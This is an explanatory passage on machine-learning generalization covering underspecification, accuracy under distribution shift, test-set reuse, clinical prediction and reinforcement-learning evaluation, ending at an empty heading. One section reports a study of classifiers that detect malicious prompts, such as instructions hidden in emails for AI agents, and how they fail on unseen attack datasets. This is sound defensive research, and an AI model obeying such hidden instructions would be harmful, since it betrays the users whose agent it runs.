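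In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained model and used the same training examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer differed.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on development data, which came from the same source as the training data but wasn't used for training. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the copies' accuracy on pairs where this shortcut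 fails, compared with the 50% that guessing would score.

| Type of sentence | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| With a conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types | 5% | 28% | 55% |

Copies that scored within 1.2 points of each other on familiar data were as much as 66 points apart on swapped sentences, and they also seem to have learned different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up that divided the copies into those that used syntax and those that treated a sentence as a bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which means that gradually changing one copy's weights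 into those of a copy from the other group produces intermediate models that do worse than either.

Choosing the copy with the highest validation score would not have helped much. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), 1,000 copies of the smaller of two BERT models had test errors with a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from the particular test set used. The top 15% of copies by validation score beat the average copy by only 0.09 points on the test set. Validation scores were more informative for the larger BERT model, whose copies differed more, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points.

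### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score similarly on held-out data from the training source. These models may behave differently on data from other sources. They distinguish underspecification from the case where the best possible model for the training source has to use a spurious feature, and one would expect all the models to fail in the same way. With underspecification, some models may be fine, but the training procedure does not favour them.

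Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ the average number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

so early case counts reveal this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.3 per day. Then $\beta = 0.8$ with $D = 2$ fits the data as well as $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 20$. The first pair implies that about 8% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 58%. Holding back some of the early data as a test set wouldn't help, because both models would fit it equally well.

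D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so developers usually group them into clusters and use one variant from each. The choice of variant hardly affected accuracy on British test participants, who resembled the people in the training data. On participants classed as "non-British", accuracy varied far more. The rank correlation between the models' accuracies on the two groups was only 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20). Like the hull and the blue water, the variants in a cluster usually occur together in the training data but can occur separately elsewhere.

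D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a neural network that detects eye damage from diabetes, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these photographs than on the ordinary test set. The new set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance even after accounting for this ($p = 0.007$).

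The vision experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
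| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on pixelated ones. Underspecification explains only these differences between copies. The fall in accuracy from 76% to 20% affected all of them, and even the best copy was a poor model for pixelated images.

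The ResNet-50 copies also had nearly equal accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings and positions. But two copies gave different answers on 51% of its images, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet images of the same classes. This increase would have been a useful warning, and a developer could have measured it without labels.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models on data designed for the intended use, but they found that success on one such test often poorly predicts success on another. When they repeated the BERT experiment with 100 copies of a larger version, accuracies on most pairs of tests were only weakly correlated. The correlation between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

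### When higher familiar accuracy means lower accuracy on new data

With underspecification, validation accuracy doesn't help a developer choose between copies. It can also lead the developer to choose a model that does worse on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found this on Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from different hospitals on which agreement had also been a poor guide.

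Researchers started with ten networks trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the final layer of each, using ten new seeds and every training length from one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within almost every group that shared a starting network, the models with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one.

The models differed little in accuracy on the familiar hospitals, so Teney and colleagues also trained final layers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. These models covered a wider range of accuracy and showed the pattern more clearly. As accuracy on the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy on the new hospital first rose, then fell.

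Teney and colleagues then looked at five other datasets, using ordinary training and several common variations on it, and found some trade-off on four of them.

| Task | What changes | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting research abstracts by field | Time period | Clear trade-off |
| Recognising land birds and water birds | Usual backgrounds reversed | Clear trade-off |
| Detecting toxic comments | Score taken on the worst group | Trade-off when training the whole network, minimal when training only the final layer |
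| Classifying yearbook portraits | Time period | Mostly positive, small trade-off among the best models |
| Predicting hospital readmission | Time period | Mostly positive |

These cases don't settle the hypothesis, because Teney and colleagues didn't test a rule that penalises the gap between training and validation scores. They identified the best models for new data by test-domain validation, which a developer can't use in practice. Training for longer usually widens the gap, so a rule that penalises it would tend to choose an earlier version of a model. That version could be better where accuracy on new data falls late in training, but the rule could also choose a version from a stage when more training would improve accuracy on both familiar and new data.

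### How the choice of models hid the pattern

Teney and colleagues give several reasons why earlier surveys missed these trade-offs. One is that the surveys often compared different networks after a fixed amount of training. The invented figures below show how this can hide a trade-off within each network.

| Network | Passes through the data | Accuracy, familiar hospitals | Accuracy, new hospital |
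|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 97.0% | 82% |
| G | 10 | 98.0% | 78% |
| H | 1 | 97.2% | 92% |
| H | 10 | 98.2% | 88% |

More training lowers accuracy on the new hospital by four points in both networks. But in a survey of only the versions with ten passes, the network with higher accuracy on familiar data also does better on the new hospital. When Teney and colleagues kept only their ordinary models with ten passes and plotted all the starting networks together, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on familiar data and very different accuracy on the new hospital. Wenzel and colleagues had found the same band in an earlier survey and interpreted it as a sign of underspecification.

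Using many architectures doesn't necessarily solve this, because different architectures can learn similar features. Selecting models by validation accuracy makes the problem worse. Training-domain validation, one of the selection rules in DomainBed, rejects any model that is more accurate on new data but less accurate on familiar data. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose developers tuned every method for accuracy on familiar data, got 98–99% with all of them, and reported no correlation with accuracy on new data. A correlation would have been hard to detect across such a narrow range.

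This criticism applies to benchmarks that report only the selected models. It doesn't show that most of these benchmarks miss a reversal, and Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how common reversals are. Zaveri, for example, measured all 64 settings, including models with lower validation accuracy, and still found a strong positive correlation on both datasets.

### Reversal by label noise

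Wrong labels can turn the positive relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data into a negative one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens when a model memorises the wrong labels and the data contains many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $\hat w_i$, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. The relevant features alone are enough to separate the two classes perfectly. The shift leaves those features unchanged but adds a random amount to each nuisance feature, with mean $\nu_i$. These amounts are independent, and a parameter $\sigma$ limits how far they stray from their means. If the classifier uses $n$ nuisance features, the theorem requires three conditions:

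1. **Sensitivity.** The weight on each of these $n$ features has a size between $\tau$ and $M$.
2. **Alignment.** The shift pushes against the classifier on average. Summing over the same features, $-\sum \hat w_i \nu_i \ge \gamma \sum |\hat w_i|$ for some $\gamma > 0$.
3. **Small margins.** No input that the classifier calls positive has a total above $\tau\gamma n$.

Let $C$ be the largest total among the inputs called positive. For each such input, the probability that the shift changes the answer is at least

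$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

For example, if $\tau$ and $M$ are both 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.5, $\sigma$ is 1 and $C$ is 2.5, the shift changes on average at least 19% of the positive answers of a classifier that uses 60 nuisance features, and at least 96% if it uses 100. A further result relaxes the third condition, so that only some of the inputs need small margins.

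Label noise matters because of the first condition. The relevant features don't predict a wrong label, so a classifier that memorises the label has to put weight on irrelevant ones. Larger datasets contain more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the labels flipped, adding training data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it after the shift. When all the labels were correct, adding data raised both accuracies.

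The second condition is hard to meet. In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues chose the shift to harm each trained classifier. The two accuracies were inversely related when the shift was within 45 degrees of the most damaging direction, and the relation became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. This fits the theory of Miller and colleagues, in which a shift in a random direction does little harm. Outside a simulation, a spurious feature can align the shift with the damaging direction, because the classifier relies on the feature and the shift changes how it relates to the label.

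Sanyal and colleagues tested this with more than 400 networks on satellite images. In the main training set, 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing between world region and type of object. They also corrupted labels with probability 0.5, an extreme rate. The new images came from a later period and did not follow the pairing.

| Training conditions | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|
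| Noisy labels, fully memorised | Inverse |
| Correct labels, fully memorised | Positive |
| Noisy labels, not fully memorised | Positive but weaker |
| Noisy labels, no pairing of region and object | Almost none |

The first row is a counterexample to choosing the model with the smallest score gap. All the networks in it had 100% training accuracy, so the network with the smallest gap had the highest accuracy on familiar data, and such networks tended to do worst on the new images.

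The third row suggests that a developer who knows some training labels are wrong can treat a perfect training score as a warning, and stop training earlier or regularise more strongly. In this experiment, validation accuracy then became a useful guide again.

### Agreement through shared errors

In other cases, the BERT copies agreed because they made the same mistakes. Their average accuracy on passive sentences was 1%. Answers on HANS count only as "implies" or "does not imply", so two wrong copies always agree, and an average pair must have agreed on at least about 98% of these sentences. A developer who looked for disagreement would have found some on the swapped sentences but almost none on the passive ones, where the copies did worst.

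Shared errors also occurred on familiar data. The average pair of copies agreed on 93.1% of the development examples, although each copy was wrong on about 16%. Since the pair differed on only 6.9% of examples, both copies must have made the same mistake on at least 9%. All 100 copies were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 examples. McCoy and colleagues point out that some of these examples arguably have wrong labels, so some of the shared error may come from the labels rather than the models.

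The ResNet-50 copies often disagreed on ObjectNet but still shared many errors. Each was wrong on about 74% of the images, and a pair disagreed on 51%, so the pair must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) connected this kind of agreement to spurious features in *Accuracy on the Curve*. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In a typical set-up, 90% of the training data came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the new data was split evenly between the two. In three of the datasets, the groups differed in a spurious feature. For example, the majority group was indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and the minority group was outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

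On these three datasets, the models' accuracies on the two groups followed a curve, even on the probit scale. Along part of the curve, models that were more accurate on the majority group were less accurate on the minority group. The curve bent more when the spurious feature matched the label more often in training. On the three datasets without a spurious feature, the accuracies followed a straight line on the probit scale, as in the earlier surveys.

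The mixture of groups can change which model is chosen. Suppose two boat detectors have these accuracies, where the minority consists of boats on land and open water without boats.

| Detector | Majority | Minority | Familiar data (90:10) | New data (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 75% |
| K | 96% | 40% | 90.4% | 68% |

Validation accuracy favours K, which relies more heavily on the water, but J is better on the new data.

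Suppose the developer trains a second copy of K to estimate K's accuracy from how often the two copies agree. If the copies made independent mistakes within each group, they would agree on about 72% of the new photographs, which is close to their accuracy of 68%. If both copies made exactly the same mistakes because of the water, they would agree on 100%.

Liang and colleagues found this effect on all three datasets with a spurious feature. Agreement between models was higher than their accuracy, so a developer who used the agreement-on-the-line method would have overestimated accuracy on new data. On the datasets without a spurious feature, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly. The usual check that the agreement line is straight offers some protection, but Lee and colleagues showed that the line can remain straight when accuracy does not follow it.

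Models with different architectures and training data might share fewer mistakes than similar models do. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined how much large vision models differ in their internal representations of the same image. The study compared which reference images the models placed closest to each image. A small network could partly predict this overlap from a single model's representation, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.77 across six models, so the differences depend systematically on the image. But overlap doesn't establish that the models are right, because two models could both place a photograph of a boat in a shed closest to photographs of garages.

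### Features of the data that predict each outcome

Surveys have found that models that do better on familiar data often also do better under natural shifts, and the counterexamples don't overturn that finding. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) compared two network designs for outlining damaged areas in brain scans for multiple sclerosis. Scores fell by more than 10 points on scans from new locations, but the better design led by about two points on both familiar and new scans. Someone relying on validation scores would have overestimated performance at a new hospital but still chosen the better design.

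Teney and colleagues arrange the possible outcomes roughly by the size of the shift, from a positive relation under mild shifts to uniformly poor accuracy under extreme ones. But in the satellite experiment, the relation also changed with the label noise and how far training went, even though the new images were the same. The other studies suggest that further features of the data matter too.

| Outcome | Features of the data that make it likely | Example |
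|---|---|---|
| The two accuracies rise together | The useful features keep their meaning, and the models have not memorised many wrong labels | Brain scans from new locations |
| Similar familiar accuracy, very different accuracy on new data | Several features predict the label about equally well in training but separate later | Genetic variants that occur together |
| One accuracy rises as the other falls | A feature that helps on familiar data misleads on new data, sometimes in combination with memorised label noise | Birds on reversed backgrounds |
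| High agreement, low accuracy | One shortcut is so easy to learn that nearly every model learns it | BERT on passive sentences |

A developer can sometimes recognise these features in advance. They may know enough about the subject to expect a background or a hospital's equipment to change, and they can audit the labels to find out how many are wrong. Testing the copies on unlabelled new inputs can reveal the second outcome if they begin to disagree much more often, but it can't distinguish the first outcome from the last, because agreement may be high in both.

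Labels from the new source can distinguish these models, and the number needed depends on how much their accuracies differ. On the swapped sentences, the best BERT copy would get about 13 of 20 right and the worst would get none, so 20 labels would almost certainly be enough to tell them apart. Reliably detecting a two-percentage-point difference between models with about 80% accuracy would take more than 3,000 labels if their mistakes were independent.

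## Tests on data from new sources: image benchmarks, medicine and language models

Labeled data from a new source can show whether a model works outside its original source, which scores on the original data leave uncertain. Several research groups have collected such data. Some gathered new photographs using the same procedure as for the old ones, so little change in scores would be expected. Others tested trained models on patients from different clinical trials, or on attacks from datasets the models had never seen.

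### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, two of the re-created datasets used in the surveys of many models. By then, researchers had compared models on the original test sets for almost ten years, and many suspected the models had become tuned to those particular images.

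Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. They took new images from the same sources: a collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10, and Flickr photographs from a similar period for ImageNet. They gave labellers the original instructions. They then tested about 30 models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and more than 60 models on 10,000 new ImageNet images.

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows some of these models. Random features and Fisher vectors are methods from before deep networks became dominant.

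| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
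| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The original scores were poor predictors of accuracy on the new images, but the models' ranking changed little. On CIFAR-10, a developer who picked the model with the highest original accuracy would also have had the most accurate model on the new images. On ImageNet, the same rule would have selected PNASNet, which came third on the new images, less than 0.1 points behind the most accurate model.

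### Why the scores fell

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues divided the rise in error into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test set and $S'$ the new one, and let $D$ and $D'$ be the populations of images from which the old and new procedures draw. Then

$$\text{err}_{S'} - \text{err}_{S} = \underbrace{(\text{err}_{D} - \text{err}_{S})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(\text{err}_{D'} - \text{err}_{D})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(\text{err}_{S'} - \text{err}_{D'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

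The adaptivity term is large if years of tuning have fitted the models to the old test images. The distribution term is large if the new procedure yields harder images. The sampling term reflects chance in which images were drawn for the new test set. Chance can't explain the result, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most 2 percentage points either way.

Recht and colleagues could not tell from a single model whether accuracy dropped because of tuning on the old test set or because the new images came from a different distribution, so they compared models of different ages. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost more accuracy than the early models, but they lost less. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 extra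 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test set came with about 1.1.

Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their candidate pool. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder. It is a little alarming that a difference this subtle, which they had worked hard to avoid, lowered the models' accuracy by about as much as five years of progress on ImageNet had raised it.

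### Ranking models by the size of the drop

As in the CIFAR-10.2 example, ranking these ImageNet models by how little accuracy they lost would lead a developer to some strange choices. NASNet and PNASNet would reasonably come first and second in the table, but Fisher vectors would come third, ahead of ResNet-152, despite getting 76% of the new images wrong.

The fitted line explains why the drop is so uninformative. For ImageNet it is

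$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

so a model with 80% accuracy on the old images should lose about 11.4 points and one with 60% about 13.6. Twenty points of accuracy correspond to about two points of drop. The uncertainty in each new score is up to 1 point either way, so for two models of similar quality, the difference between their drops is mostly noise.

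The drop in accuracy is a better guide on CIFAR-10, where the line is steeper and the better models clearly lost less. But the original accuracies already rank the models almost correctly, so the drop adds little information.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Rebuilding a test set always leaves some doubt about whether the new images match the old. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, mostly avoids this problem because it usually splits a single test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set and see their score on the public part each time, so the public part is a holdout set that they use thousands of times. Scores on the private part, which nobody has tuned on, decide the winner at the end.

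*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the submissions' public and private scores were nearly equal. In the other, the organisers confirmed that the public and private test data weren't drawn in the same way.

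If contestants had overfitted the public part, the best public scores should be the most inflated. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, the public scores of the top tenth overstated their private scores by about 1 point. With test sets as large as that competition's, chance would produce a difference of only about 0.2 points, so the overstatement was probably real, but it was too small to matter much. In a speech-recognition competition, the public scores of the top tenth understated their private scores by about the same amount.

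Larger differences among the top submissions appeared in two other competitions, both with limited data. One had a public test set of 90 examples. The other had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and the organisers split the recordings into public and private parts by person.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that shifts between datasets may be a more pressing problem than the reuse of test sets. Their result also counts against the hypothesis about score gaps, because submissions of every quality, weak or strong, had small gaps between public and private scores. Almost any model should score similarly on two random parts of a large test set.

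### Why reuse did so little harm

In theory, reusing a test set can cause much larger errors. If researchers choose $k$ models in advance and test them on $n$ examples, the largest error in any measured score is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If they choose each model based on earlier scores, the largest error can grow to about $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 1,000 models and the 50,000 images in the original ImageNet validation set, these formulas give about 1 and 14 percentage points, ignoring constants.

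Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer an explanation based on agreement between models. They measured how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same image, for all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. If the models made mistakes independently, this would happen on 62% of images on average, but it happened on 85%.

If two models are right and wrong on almost the same images, a test set that overstates one's accuracy overstates the other's by about the same amount. Picking the best of a thousand such models therefore gains almost nothing from luck. Mania and colleagues use this to bound how many models can be tested reliably. By the standard calculation, about 257,000 models chosen in advance, with the average accuracy of this group, can be tested before the chance that any measured score is off by more than a percentage point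 exceeds 5%. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

They see this as one explanation among several. Other researchers have pointed to the large number of classes in ImageNet, and to the habit of paying attention to a new score only when it beats the previous best. The similarity result doesn't prove that a researcher who tried to exploit the test set would fail.

This kind of agreement helped keep the ranking of models on the old test set reliable, but it is not evidence that the models are right. The 66 models were wrong on 24.4% of images on average. Given the 85% figure, an average pair was wrong together on about 17% of images, compared with about 6% if their mistakes were independent. Their similarity also did not prevent essentially the same models from all losing 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images.

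### Clinical trials

The source of the data often matters much more in medicine than it did for these photographs. A clinical trial recruits patients at particular hospitals under one set of rules, and its staff rate symptoms in an agreed way. Cross-validation within the trial keeps these conditions the same in every fold, much as randomly dividing the boat photographs keeps the blue water in every split.

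Chekroud and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested models on several independent trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The models predicted outcomes well for patients in the trial used to develop them, but no better than chance for patients in the other trials. Training on several trials together and predicting the one left out didn't help.

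This result is worse than the ImageNet one, where the models lost some accuracy but kept most of it and their ranking. When every candidate model performs at chance, no selection rule can pick a better one. The failure concerns one illness and one type of prediction, so it doesn't show that clinical models in general fail this badly. Performance dropped less on brain scans of multiple sclerosis patients from new locations, and the better model design kept its lead there.

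### Holding out whole datasets of malicious prompts

Developers who already have data from several sources can run this kind of test before release. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran such a test on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as instructions that an attacker hides in an email for an AI agent to read. The benchmark contained about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. Each classifier was a linear model whose input was the internal activations of a language model processing the prompt.

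Fomin scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. For classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B, the three ways of testing gave these results:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Held-out test sets from the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Each dataset held out in turn | 0.912 |

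When Fomin trained the classifier without one of the datasets and then tested it on that dataset, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Its cross-validation and test-set results had differed by 0.1 points, so under the hypothesis it should have been very robust.

The drop also varied a great deal between language models that cross-validation could hardly tell apart.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets held out |
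|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The Llama classifier had the lowest cross-validation score of the four but the second highest on unseen datasets. This resembles underspecification, but the classifiers differ in their underlying language model as well as their random numbers. On one dataset of attacks on AI agents, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B classifier caught none.

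Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare the Llama classifier's accuracy on each test set with and without that dataset in the training data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
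| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

The two accuracies come from somewhat different samples, so small differences between them mean little. But the table is another example where a larger gap didn't mean lower accuracy. The classifier was more accurate on the unseen Enron emails than on the unseen deepset prompts, even though its gap on Enron was more than six times as large.

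### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

The likely cause is that the classifier partly learned which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. A prompt that looks like an Enron email is harmless, and one with the elaborate role-play found in WildJailbreak is probably an attack. These cues work on every random split because each split contains prompts from every dataset.

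Fomin checked how recognisable the datasets are by training a separate classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using a language model's raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts those activations into a long list of mostly inactive features that are easier to interpret.

To find the features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after retraining without dataset $i$. The retention of feature $j$ is

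$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means that the weight hardly depends on any single dataset. One feature fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, yet kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out. With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features counted as shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share on Llama from 14% to 56%.

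Still, the evidence doesn't show that these shortcuts cause the whole gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could replace them. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where identifying the dataset doesn't give the answer.

A different experiment by Fomin suggests that the problem is hard to fix because the information that identifies a dataset overlaps with the information that identifies an attack. A developer therefore can't simply delete one and keep the other. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved performance by more than 0.7 points.

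Holding out whole datasets worked poorly as a rule for selecting models in DomainBed. Fomin instead uses it to estimate how far accuracy will fall, and found it far more informative than another random split. The estimate still depends on which datasets the developer has. If they were all put together in a similar way, the real drop will be larger than estimated.

### Language models and the oracle performance gap

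With language models, even the distinction between training and test data can lose its meaning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions to problems and training rewards those that reach the correct answer. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another, the "oracle", directly on its test split, then scored both on the test split. If $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ are the two accuracies, the oracle performance gap is

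$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

This measure is the share of the oracle's accuracy that a model loses by not having seen the test problems. The numerator is the extra accuracy a model gets on problems from having trained on them. The measure compares two models on one split, whereas a score gap usually compares one model's scores on two splits. But by the identity from stability theory, the numerator equals the expected gap between training and test scores, provided that both splits come from the same source and are the same size.

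The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. MATH and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, DeepScaler is a harder set, and HeadQA has questions about healthcare. The last column gives the results of ordinary supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate written solutions.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | OPG | OPG, supervised training |
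|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% | 32.01% |

After reinforcement learning, having seen the test problems barely improved the model's score on them. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with a smaller Qwen model, a Llama model and a different training algorithm. They take this as a sign that the benchmarks are redundant, with test problems so similar to the training problems that they hardly count as unseen.

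The small gap may reflect the training method as much as the benchmark. An oracle that had memorised the answers to the MATH test would have scored close to 100%, but this one scored 74%. It evidently memorised little during reinforcement learning, perhaps because a reward for a correct answer carries far less information than a written solution. Training on a tenth of the MATH training set already raised the model's score from 68.80% to 73.64%, so most of the gain may have come from drawing out skills the model already had.

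The models with small gaps did perform better here. On MATH, supervised training on worked solutions had a gap of 35% and left the model at 42% accuracy, well below where it started. A developer could have picked the better of the two methods by comparing either their gaps or their test scores.

### Three stress tests

Chen and colleagues then looked for weaknesses that the test split didn't reveal. They first divided MATH into five levels of difficulty and trained one model on each. The five models had nearly the same average score across all the levels, but those trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, while those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones.

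For the second test, they pooled 44,785 problems from the benchmarks and trained a model on 2,000 that were close together in meaning. They then tested it on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from those 2,000. The table gives the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in points.

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
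| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models makes it fairly clear that the benefit of training faded with distance. The negative numbers at the end are weaker evidence that training did harm, because a loss of 2.5 points on 80 problems is a net loss of two problems.

In the third test, Chen and colleagues rewrote math problems so that each stated a false rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed that rule. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one example, the model used the standard order of operations instead of the one stated in the problem.

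Three reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of these problems solvable, so faulty problems can explain only a small part of the drop. But the comparison covers only models after reinforcement learning, and a model without that training might have failed just as often. The test therefore shows that a model can have a near-zero oracle performance gap and still have a severe weakness, but it doesn't show that the training caused the weakness. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do.

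### Held-out benchmarks in automated alignment research

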